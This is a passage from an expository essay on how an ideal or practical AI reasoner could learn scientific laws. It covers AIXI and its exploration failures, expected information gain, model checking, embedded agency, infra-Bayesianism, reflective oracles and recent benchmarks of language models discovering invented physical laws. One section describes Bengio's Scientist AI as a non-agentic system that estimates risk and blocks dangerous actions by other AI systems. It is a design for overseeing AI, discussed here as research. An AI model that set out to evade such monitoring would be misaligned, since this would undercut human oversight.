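In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, published an approximation to AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. It assumes that each binary digit depends on a limited number of the digits just before it, and it weighs every hypothesis about how many of them matter. Under some hypotheses only the last digit matters, under others more do, and under others the number varies with what the recent digits are. If up to ten digits can matter, there are about 10^181 such hypotheses, far more than could have been tried one by one in the history of the universe. But the hypotheses share most of their parts, so the program can update the exact Bayesian average over all of them by changing only 11 sets of stored numbers per digit.

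The program learned from experience alone to play simple games, including noughts and crosses, a small version of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. It would learn very little from a webcam. To compare a pixel with the same pixel in the previous uncompressed frame, it would have to look back more than seven million digits, and it has no way to represent a moving object.

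Neural networks can approximate a much wider range of hypotheses. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs. If 8/9 of the training sequences that begin with 0101 continue with a 0, a network minimizes its average penalty by giving the next 0 a probability of 8/9. A perfectly trained network would therefore make the same predictions as a Bayesian who weighed all the programs, without listing them. Larger networks came closer to these predictions, and the training also helped them predict other kinds of sequence. But the researchers could run each program for only a limited time, so the training data didn't include the output of slow ones.

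Ordinary language models learn from human text, so there is less reason to expect them to follow Bayes' rule. In 2025 Ritwik Gupta and colleagues showed language models the results of biased coin tosses. The models often began with poor priors but then updated their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The same year, Linlu Qiu and colleagues gave models the harder task of recommending flights to a simulated traveller over five rounds, inferring the traveller's preferences from the traveller's choices. Most models improved little after the first round, while an exact Bayesian program kept improving. Training models to imitate that program's guesses, including its early mistakes, made them much better at the task, and some of the improvement carried over to recommending hotels and products.

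The two experiments suggest that language models can learn to update sensibly but do not always do so by default. In both, the researchers could calculate the correct posterior because there were few hypotheses. Nobody can do that when choosing between theories of gravity, so a similar test of scientific judgement would be much harder to design.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a system that approximates Bayesian reasoning about the world. He and his colleagues described the design, Scientist AI, in February 2025. They present it as a safer alternative to AI agents because it would explain and predict without goals of its own. The design has two main parts.

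1. A world model generates theories that could explain the data. Ideally, it would produce each theory as often as the theory's posterior probability warrants.
2. An inference machine answers questions with probabilities, averaging over the theories instead of relying on the best one.

Suppose someone asks whether an experiment would be dangerous. One theory has a posterior probability of 0.6 and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while another has a posterior probability of 0.4 and predicts a 30% chance. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 12.6%, much higher than the 1% predicted by the more probable theory alone. Bengio and his colleagues propose using such estimates to block dangerous actions by other AI systems and to help human scientists.

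Both parts would use neural networks that do most of their computation during training, so that they could answer later questions quickly without searching through theories from the beginning each time. The design therefore depends on stored abstractions, as *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* would lead us to expect. The system's designers argue that more computation would bring the answers closer to the correct Bayesian ones. This is reasonable for many questions, but Dagum and Luby's theorem makes it unlikely that any network of practical size could answer every question accurately. A network could also assign high probability to a wrong answer when a question is unlike those in its training, and the theory gives no general way to detect this.

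Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. In January 2026 he told Fortune that this work had made him much more optimistic about avoiding the worst risks of AI.

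## Choosing observations and experiments

If a reasoner's data fit two theories equally well, it cannot determine which is right by computing more. The reasoner that could not tell a falling apple from an accelerating spaceship was in this position. It needs different data, and often it can get them only by running an experiment.

### Watching and intervening

Suppose a webcam shows a panel with a red lamp and a green lamp, which change too quickly for the camera to show which changes first. Each lamp is lit in half of the frames, and in 90% of frames both are lit or both are dark. At least three arrangements would produce this.

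- The green lamp has a sensor pointed at the red one and copies it 90% of the time.
- The red lamp has the sensor, and copies the green one 90% of the time.
- A hidden switch controls both lamps, and each independently obeys it about 94.7% of the time. The lamps then match with probability 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.9.

Under all three hypotheses, a frame shows both lamps lit with probability 0.45, both dark with probability 0.45, and each of the two mismatches with probability 0.05. The likelihoods are equal, so even a million frames would not change the odds.

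Now someone connects the red lamp to a battery so that it stays on. If the green lamp copies the red one, it will be lit 90% of the time. Under the other two arrangements, it will be lit only 50% of the time. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with the word "do". The probability of green given that the red lamp happens to be on is 0.9 in every case, but the probability of green given do(red on) is 0.9 or 0.5. If green does copy red, each trial supplies an average of

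0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits,

and ten trials raise the odds to about 40 to 1. Forcing the green lamp on would then separate the other two arrangements.

Observation alone is sometimes enough. If the lamps changed slowly, the order of the changes would be evidence of how they are connected, though a hidden switch that reached the green lamp more slowly would also make the red one change first. Choosing when and where to look can also help. Astronomers in 1919 could not move the Sun, so they waited for an eclipse. A reasoner needs to know which arrangement is right if it wants to turn the green lamp off, but not if it only has to predict the feed.

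### Cavendish's balance

The webcam could not show whether two apples attract each other. Cavendish measured such an attraction in 1797 and 1798, with apparatus that the clergyman John Michell had designed. He hung a wooden arm 1.8 m long from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end. He then brought a lead ball of about 158 kg close to each small one, placed so that both pulls turned the arm the same way. With the centres 22.5 cm apart, each small ball accelerated by

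a = GM/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 158) / 0.225² ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ m/s²,

nearly 8,000 times as much as the apples.

The Earth's pull on the small balls was almost 50 million times stronger, but it acted downwards and equally on both ends, so it did not turn the arm. The wire resisted twisting so weakly that the arm took about 14 minutes to swing back and forth once. If a full swing takes T seconds, a steady acceleration a shifts the arm's resting position by a(T/2π)², which was about 3.7 mm here.

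Moving air was the main disturbance, so Cavendish kept the balance in a wooden case inside a closed room, moved the heavy balls with pulleys from outside, and read the arm's position through telescopes set in the walls. He heated the heavy balls to see how far the resulting draughts could push the arm, and tried magnets to see whether magnetism was moving it. He also moved the heavy balls to the other side of the small ones, which reversed the pull. Any effect that stayed the same, such as a permanent twist in the wire, cancelled out when he compared the two positions.

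Reversing the pull moved the arm by about 7.5 mm, and he could read its position to about 0.25 mm. One such comparison provides hundreds of bits of evidence for attraction, by the formula used for the falling apple.

The critic titotal uses the balance to argue that scientists have to isolate variables. The argument is sound, although the rod turned by nearly a quarter of a degree, not the fifty-millionth of a degree given in the post. The post's figure probably comes from the ratio between the two forces.

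### Expected information gain

A reasoner that can choose its experiments needs a way to compare them beforehand. The British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed one in 1956. It starts from the entropy of a set of probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment a is the average reduction in entropy it would bring:

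EIG(a) = H(prior) − Σ P(o | a) × H(posterior after o), summed over every possible outcome o.

The same number equals the uncertainty about the outcome minus the average uncertainty about it that would remain if the reasoner knew which hypothesis was true. This difference is often easier to calculate.

Suppose the reasoner watching the lamps assigns a probability of 0.5 to green copying red, 0.1 to red copying green and 0.4 to the hidden switch. If it forces the red lamp on, the green one will be lit with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so its uncertainty about the green lamp is 0.881 bits. If it knew the arrangement, its average uncertainty would be 0.5 × 0.469 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.734 bits. The difference is 0.147 bits.

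| Option | Uncertainty about the outcome | Uncertainty if the arrangement were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch one more frame | 1.469 | 1.469 | 0 |
| Force the green lamp on | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.048 |
| Force the red lamp on | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |

Forcing the red lamp on is the best choice and is about three times as informative as forcing the green one on. Watching the lamps without intervening provides no useful information, even though its outcome is the least predictable.

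Without noise, a single well-chosen experiment can settle a question. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated room where a red ball and a blue ball swapped colours when they collided, and swapped back when they collided again. Two laws could explain this: either colliding balls exchange colours, or each ball flips from one colour to the other. If the two laws are equally likely, another collision between red and blue would give 0 bits of information, because both laws predict a swap. A collision between two red balls would give 1 bit, because they stay red under the exchange law and turn blue under the flipping law. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran this experiment and the balls stayed red, which ruled out the flipping law.

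Choosing the most informative next step can be a poor strategy. A balance like Cavendish's reveals nothing about gravity until someone uses it, so a reasoner that looked only one step ahead would never build one. To see the value of building it, a reasoner has to compare whole plans, and with ten possible actions at each step there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps.

### Chaos and the need to measure again

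In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, which strictly limits how much even a very good reasoner can calculate without measuring. Imagine a pointer whose position on a dial is a number between 0 and 1. Every second, a machine doubles the number and drops any whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Any error in the starting position doubles as well. Someone who measures the position to 30 binary digits, or about one part in a billion, cannot predict where the pointer will be after 30 seconds. More intelligence would not extend the prediction, and a measurement a thousand times more precise would extend it by only ten seconds.

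Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this to real systems, where quantum effects guarantee some initial error. For example, they reported that detailed weather forecasts became worse than historical averages after about ten days. Google DeepMind has since claimed that its GenCast system outperforms the leading conventional forecasts up to 15 days ahead, so there was some room for improvement. But nobody expects to predict next year's storms from today's measurements.

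A reasoner can sometimes predict a chaotic system's statistics even when it can't predict individual outcomes. For example, it could work out that the pointer spends equal time in every part of the dial. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably. Chaos is less of an obstacle to finding laws, because anyone who reads the pointer once a second will soon notice the doubling. Its main consequence is that a reasoner must keep measuring or keep the chaos out. Cavendish, for example, shut the room because he could not have calculated the effect of every draught.

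### Why AIXI may never run the experiment

AIXI compares whole plans. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the formula for its choices, which amounts to following the policy π that maximises

Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν.

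A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The weight w(ν) starts at 2^(−K(ν)) and changes by Bayes' rule, and V(π, ν) is the policy's expected reward in environment ν, with later rewards counting for less. The formula includes no separate reward for knowledge, so AIXI will do an experiment only if it expects the result to bring at least as much reward as it gives up by doing the experiment.

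Suppose AIXI has two buttons. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5. AIXI assigns a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that the right button always gives a reward of 1, and 0.6 to the hypothesis that pressing it breaks the machine, which then never gives any reward again. The right button is worth 0.4 on average and the left one 0.5, so AIXI presses the left one. This gives it no evidence about the right one, so the probabilities never change. If the right button does give a reward of 1, AIXI will get only half the available reward forever.

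Given those probabilities, caution is reasonable, but the 0.6 may come only from the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy, even one of doing nothing, there is a universal machine that makes AIXI follow it for as long as the expected reward stays above some small amount ε. They call the resulting prior dogmatic. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once AIXI deviates. Since AIXI never deviates, it never sees any evidence against this environment.

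The bias can be very small. With ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only ten extra bits to run the programs of an ordinary one. Solomonoff's reasoner would lose about ten bits of prediction accuracy in total from this bias, because it tests its hypotheses against every new digit, whatever it predicts. *AIXIjs* (2017) makes the same contrast between acting agents and passive learners. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

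AIXI can also explore too little under an ordinary prior. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that it fails to learn to act optimally in some computable environments. For example, AIXI may face a locked door that could open one day, and it loses a little reward each time it tries the door. The prior probabilities of all the possible opening dates add up to no more than one, so the probability left for later dates shrinks towards zero. Eventually the expected gain from another attempt is smaller than the reward it would lose, so AIXI stops trying and does not discover the door if it opens later.

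Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which makes an agent start collecting rewards before it has explored enough. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it is not guaranteed to learn the consequences of the actions it avoids, which a scientist often wants to know.

### Thompson sampling and knowledge-seeking agents

One fix is Thompson sampling, which the American statistician William Thompson introduced in 1933. The agent picks one environment at random, according to the posterior probabilities, and acts as if that environment were the true one. After a while it updates the probabilities and picks again. With the two buttons, it would have a 40% chance of pressing the right one each time it picked an environment. A dogmatic prior can delay this exploration but not prevent it.

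*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's future reward and the best possible reward shrinks to zero if the true environment is on the agent's list. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some mild conditions, its average loss per step shrinks to zero too. Neither result establishes how long this takes.

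Thompson sampling can explore wastefully. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.99, and one of 100 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. An agent with 100 presses should press the 0.99 button every time, which earns only 1 unit less in total than always pressing the best button. An agent using Thompson sampling would try about 50 of the other buttons before finding the best one. It also tries only actions that would be best under some hypothesis, so it may never learn about the rest of its world.

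Orseau proposed several knowledge-seeking agents, which replace the reward in AIXI's formula with a measure of what the agent learns. In one version, the agent seeks observations it considers improbable. This works in a world without chance but fails in a noisy one. The agent would watch the lamps forever because watching has the most uncertain outcome, even though it teaches the agent nothing. A later version seeks information gain instead, and would force the red lamp on. According to Leike and colleagues, an agent that maximises information gain explores the possible environments completely, so it can predict the results even of policies it is not following.

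A pure knowledge-seeker ignores rewards, so in 2013 Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, an agent that seeks both knowledge and reward. It behaves like AIXI until the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, and then explores for a while. Its reward approaches the best possible one on average over time, whichever universal machine it uses. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives a stronger guarantee for Inq, a curious agent that looks only a limited distance ahead. The gap between Inq's reward and the best possible one itself shrinks to zero, whereas an average gap can shrink to zero despite bad stretches.

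To meet these guarantees, BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts will very likely be extremely harmful or dangerous, as Leike and Hutter point out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents with guarantees of this kind must try everything, over and over. Every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, then either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. An agent stuck in a trap where every action is equally bad also counts as optimal, because it can no longer do any better. A human scientist avoids some of this danger by testing a dangerous idea on a small scale first, but has to know which small tests are safe.

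### Tests with invented laws

Researchers have recently begun using simulated worlds with invented laws to test whether language models can choose experiments well. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports results from June 2026 for a system called Albert, which can run on different language models. Albert proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, chooses one, runs the experiment with simulated instruments, and repeats this for up to 24 hours. The test uses five worlds, each with about five laws.

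| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | all 5 laws | 2 laws |
| Causal relationships | all but one | all |
| Ecology, physics, genetics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

Newer models did much better than those from six months earlier, but the scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model with a 30% chance of finding a law per run would find it in at least one of three runs 66% of the time. ARIA also did not penalise wrong laws, so a model could gain by submitting a long list of guesses. The worlds were fully observable, with no hidden objects. ARIA has kept their details secret to keep them out of training data, which also makes the results hard for others to check. So far it has tested only models from OpenAI and Google.

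*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test with 22 worlds, some with invisible particles or an extra dimension. The model places particles, receives noisy measurements of their paths, then submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. It passes only if both are good. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%.

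To test whether the choice of experiments mattered, the researchers also had the computer place the particles at random. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments, while the open models did about equally well either way. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but gained little understanding from extra rounds. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the law's numbers. The best models failed mainly in worlds with hidden structure, often because they did too few experiments. One model missed a force that varied over time because it had measured at too few moments.

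NewtonBench, an earlier benchmark, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). It alters familiar laws, and models must recover the new equations. This is a narrower test of experimental skill because the model already knows which variables matter (*LLM-AutoSciLab*, 2026). Leading models still scored only about 30% on the complex tasks, and a little noise halved their scores. Wiemann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Martiño Ríos-García and others, who read the reasoning of AI systems in eight sciences. The systems ignored evidence in 68% of cases and changed their conclusions after a refutation in only 26%.

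In all of these tests, the model is told that there is something to discover. Yang and colleagues instead put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, let them build their own tools, and told them only to explore. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law of physics was different. A run counted as a success only if the model's report was correct and its experiments supported every claim. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports had adequate support. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because another OpenAI model judged the reports and GPT-6 Astra approved the tool designs.

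Some of the failures came from not ruling out other causes, which Cavendish took great care to do. One model, DeepSeek-Flash, pushed a ball equally hard on two kinds of floor tile and concluded that the grey tile had less friction because the ball went further on it. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of all reports for claiming a false anomaly or giving an unsupported explanation.

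GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose to 28.6% when the researchers told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue. The rate fell to 4.8% when the model couldn't build tools. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model stopped after about 40 turns either way, sometimes with its own questions still unanswered.

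## When no available hypothesis is true

Experiments can show which of a reasoner's theories is best, but most of the guarantees described so far also depend on realizability, the assumption that the true theory is among those the reasoner considers. If it isn't, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the theories the reasoner does consider.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

Suppose a machine alternates between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads only 10% of the time. A reasoner sees the results but assumes they come from a single coin with a fixed bias. It starts with nine equally probable biases, from 10% heads to 90%. After 1,000 tosses, 500 of them heads, it favors a fair coin over a 60% coin by about 700 million to 1, and over a 40% coin by the same odds. It is now practically certain that the coin is fair, so it gives the next toss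 a 50% chance of heads. Someone who had noticed that the coins alternate could predict 90% of the tosses correctly.

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where the probability goes in such cases. It collects on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂(q(x) / p(x)), summed over every possible observation x.

Here q is the true distribution and p is the hypothesis. The divergence is the average extra penalty, in bits, for predicting with p instead of q. In the example it is 0.531 bits per toss for the fair coin and 0.560 for the 40% and 60% coins. Let d(H) be the divergence of a hypothesis H, and d* the smallest divergence on the list. After n observations, and apart from rescaling,

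P(H | data) ≈ P(H) × 2^(−n(d(H) − d*)).

The gap between the two divergences is 0.029 bits per toss, which adds up to 29 bits over 1,000 tosses. Since the formula contains only the gap, the reasoner becomes confident just as quickly when its best hypothesis is badly wrong as when it is nearly right. Solomonoff's reasoner loses a limited number of bits in total, whereas this one loses about half a bit on every toss forever.

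The posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Both are equally far from the truth, and the odds between them depend on how many more heads than tails have appeared so far. After 10,000 tosses the difference is typically about 60, which gives 35 bits of evidence, or odds of more than 30 billion to 1. But heads and tails will keep overtaking each other, so the reasoner will keep switching between near certainty of one bias and near certainty of the other.

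The closest hypothesis can also mislead scientists about the quantities they care about. A reasoner that considered only Newton's theory with an unseen planet near the Sun would have become very confident about how strongly that planet pulled on Mercury.

### Checking a model against the data

Statisticians often face this problem because they rarely believe that any of their models is exactly true. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) compare using Bayesian software to hiring an agent whose interests differ from one's own. The software is built on the assumption that one of its hypotheses is the complete truth, which the scientist using it knows is false. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian assigns probability 1 to eventually finding the truth. The software assigns this probability even when the truth isn't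 among its hypotheses, so the scientist can't learn from it that the truth is missing.

They recommend testing the fitted model against the data.

1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Repeat this many times, and see whether the real data look like the simulated sets.

For a numerical test, the scientist chooses some feature T of the data and calculates how often T is larger in the simulated data than in the real data. With the two coins, T could be the number of times the result changes from one toss to the next. A fair coin changes about 500 times in 1,000 tosses, give or take 16. The real sequence changes about 820 times, which a simulation is very unlikely to match. The excess also suggests how to improve the model, because it is a sign that the results tend to alternate.

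The choice of feature matters a great deal. The number of heads would look normal. The reasoner's total penalty would too, because a prediction of 50% receives a penalty of exactly one bit whatever happens. Gelman and Shalizi draw on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severity, which is that passing a test counts in a model's favour only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong.

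In a study of American voters, Gelman and his colleagues first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey data showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect vary by state, the voting gap between rich and poor was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They used Bayesian methods to fit both models, but they never calculated the probability that either was true. After the 2008 election, the second model failed as well, and they had to extend it.

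Comparing a model's simulated data with the real data uses ordinary probabilities calculated from the model. But updating can't give probability to a model that started with none, so the decision to add one has to come from outside Bayesian updating. A check can also discredit a model before anyone has a better one, as happened to Newtonian physics around 1900. A Bayesian comparison can't do this because it needs a rival with a definite likelihood, which the catch-all hypothesis doesn't have.

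According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman accepts that his philosophy is underdeveloped. One obvious gap is the lack of a general rule for choosing which features to check, so someone who never thinks of counting the changes will not discover the second coin.

### Is a longer list enough?

The standard Bayesian reply, which Gelman and Shalizi quote from the statistician Mark Schervish, is that anyone willing to consider other models should have listed them in the first place. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody could list every model that might be correct, and that such a list would be too unwieldy to use or interpret.

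The reply is a good one for Solomonoff's reasoner, whose list of hypotheses includes a program that alternates between two coins. If that program is 50 bits longer than the fair-coin program, its better predictions make up the difference after about 94 tosses, and nobody has to choose a feature to check. If the source isn't computable, the reasoner still predicts about as well as any computable predictor.

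A physical reasoner cannot have such a list, because Putnam's argument shows that any computable method misses some computable pattern. The argument also applies to model checking, since a program that tests its hypotheses and replaces those that fail is still a computable method. The advantage of checking is that it takes little computation. A machine can count the changes in a sequence without a theory of what causes them, and can put off the computationally demanding search for a new theory until the old one fails.

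### A reasoner inside its world

A second problem is that the reasoner is part of what it is trying to predict, and a longer list of hypotheses doesn't solve this. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the task as inferring a universe that is larger than the reasoner and computes it. Rob Bensinger calls reasoners that assume a strict boundary between themselves and the world "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. His standard example is Solomonoff induction.

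AIXI has the same boundary. It receives observations and rewards from its environment and sends actions back, but its calculation takes place outside that environment. Every environment on its list is computable and AIXI is not, so no environment on the list contains AIXI. If two such agents met, each would face a world missing from its own list. AIXI also cannot directly represent that dropping an anvil on its computer would stop it from calculating.

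A machine made of ordinary parts could at least appear in its own hypotheses, but it doesn't have enough memory to represent its world exactly. A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states. A world that contains this memory and one more independent bit has 2^(N+1), so the memory can't have a separate state for each state of the world. The machine could still store the laws of physics, which may be short, but it couldn't also store the exact position of everything they apply to. Its detailed predictions therefore have to come from simplified models, which are false.

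Some worlds are hard to predict even with a complete description of them. For example, a reasoner could display its prediction of whether a lamp will be lit in the next second, while a wire from the display sets the lamp to the opposite. The wiring diagram is short and the reasoner can know it perfectly, but every definite prediction it displays will be wrong. The lamp works like Putnam's sequence, but it can be built with an ordinary wire.

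*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys such difficulties. It compares the reasoner's model to a map that has to include itself because it is a physical part of the territory, so changing the map also changes the territory. Demski and Garrabrant offer no complete solution. Logical induction can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but it deals with only part of the problem. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn the usual criticisms of AIXI into theorems. They focus on a version that uses a universal prior to predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence.

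### Wolpert's limits on inference

David Wolpert, who proved that no learning method is best on average, has proved limits on what any device can infer about a universe it is part of. The main results are in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He defines an inference device as having a setup and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees the right conclusion about whether it has that value. This definition covers observing, predicting and remembering.

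No device can infer its own conclusion in this sense, because it cannot correctly answer the question "will your conclusion be no?" Two devices also cannot infer each other if every combination of their setups is possible. Suppose device A must determine whether B will answer no, while B must determine whether A will answer yes. If A answers yes, it is right only if B answers no, but then B is wrong. If A answers no, it is right only if B answers yes, and B is again wrong.

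Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can work out what another would conclude from any setup. *Physical limits of inference* states that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device", his counterpart to a universal computer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves that two devices can never strongly infer each other, regardless of which combinations of their setups are possible.

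These limits hold for any laws of physics and any amount of computing power, so they would apply to a superintelligence. But each proof needs only one question that the device gets wrong, and those questions are about the devices' own conclusions. The limits don't prevent a reasoner from predicting Mercury's orbit, which is unaffected by what anyone concludes about it. They matter more in economics, or in a world with several powerful AI systems, where predictions change what happens.

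### Infra-Bayesianism

If a reasoner can't describe the whole world, it could use hypotheses that describe only part of it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a theory of this kind, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the set contains the real distribution. With the two coins, one hypothesis could be that odd-numbered tosses land heads at least 80% of the time, which puts no limits on even-numbered tosses.

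The reasoner judges a policy by the worst case within each set. It chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ w(H) × min E(reward | π, μ), summed over the hypotheses H,

where w(H) is the prior weight of H and the minimum is over every distribution μ in H. Suppose a correct call earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reasoner can instead pass and receive 0.6. On odd tosses, calling heads earns at least 0.8 on average. On even tosses, no way of calling guarantees more than 0.5, so the reasoner passes.

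| Reasoner | Average reward per toss |
|---|---|
| Assumes one fixed bias, and always passes | 0.60 |
| Knows only about the odd tosses | 0.75 |
| Knows about both coins | 0.90 |

The partial hypothesis is useful even though it leaves half of the tosses unexplained. The reasoner could have earned more on the even tosses by trusting the pattern.

Updating a set is harder than updating a single distribution, as a variant of a puzzle by the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows. A bag holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws one marble. If it is yellow, the reasoner wins a prize. If not, the reasoner is told so and can bet on red or black for the same prize. A plan to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mixture, because it wins on all 60 black and yellow marbles. A plan to bet on red might win with probability only 1/3, if none of the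 marbles are yellow, so the best plan is to bet on black.

Now the reasoner learns that the marble isn't yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule separately to each possible mixture, the worst case for black is that the bag has no black marbles, and the chance of winning is zero. The worst case for red is a 1/3 chance of winning. The reasoner would switch to red and abandon the better plan, even though it had already allowed for what it learned.

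Kosoy and Appel avoid this by storing two extra things with each distribution. One is the probability that it gave to what actually happened. The other is the reward it would have expected in the cases that didn't happen. For each mixture, the score for betting on black is then

P(black) + P(yellow) = 2/3,

and the worst score for betting on red, P(red) + P(yellow), is still 1/3. The reasoner keeps to its plan. The price is that its beliefs after an observation depend partly on what it would have done, and gained, if it had observed something else.

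The theory has some guarantees for learning. Kosoy's 2025 paper on imprecise bandits considers a gambler with a choice of slot machines. Each machine has an unknown set of possible payout distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set each round. For certain families of sets, she proved a limit on how far the gambler's total reward can fall below what the true sets guarantee. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in the worst case, which is what the method is designed for.

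No comparable guarantee could cover every computable environment. If one of two buttons ends all future rewards and the reasoner can't tell which, no policy that presses one does well in both possible worlds. Researchers therefore have to restrict the list, and nobody has shown that a practical restriction is broad enough for science. The real distribution still has to be in one of the sets. Very wide sets almost surely include it but support only very weak guarantees, while narrower ones can be false just as ordinary hypotheses can.

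Kosoy extended the theory in 2021 to hypotheses about a physical universe in which the reasoner has no privileged position. This version, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the boundary problem directly. However, its reasoner can never prefer that fewer computations take place in the universe.

### Reflective oracles

Other researchers kept ordinary probabilities and looked for a list of hypotheses that includes the reasoners who use it. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in a repeated game. They proved that if each player gives some prior probability to what the others actually do, the players learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. This condition on the priors is called the "grain of truth".

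The condition is hard to meet. If player 1's best strategy is missing from player 2's list, player 2 can add it. But this changes player 2's beliefs and perhaps its best strategy, which may now be missing from player 1's list. If each player instead predicts the other by running its program, the first program has to simulate the second simulating the first, and neither finishes.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution in 2015 that uses a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of producing a certain output is above a given number p. The program may use random numbers and may consult the oracle itself. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

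This last provision prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer randomly. By a fixed-point theorem, the oracle can answer all questions about all programs consistently. If a program may run forever without output, the oracle assigns the probability of that happening to the possible outputs.

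*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such an oracle to construct a list that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies of Bayesians who use the list. This solves Kalai and Lehrer's problem for a very large class of strategies. Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, or even that other players exist, the proof requires them to use Thompson sampling. The probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best response then approaches 1.

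Earlier theorems by John Nachbar seemed to rule this out, but they assumed that every random strategy on the list has a fixed one that imitates it. With a reflective oracle, some random strategies have no fixed strategy that imitates them.

A computer can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, just as it can approximate Solomonoff's predictions, but the theorems don't specify how long the players need. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all the players use the same oracle, since different oracles can give different answers about the same program. They suggest the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. They also leave a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. The existing argument that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI requires a technical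 condition that nobody has shown to hold for any list.

### Predicting oneself

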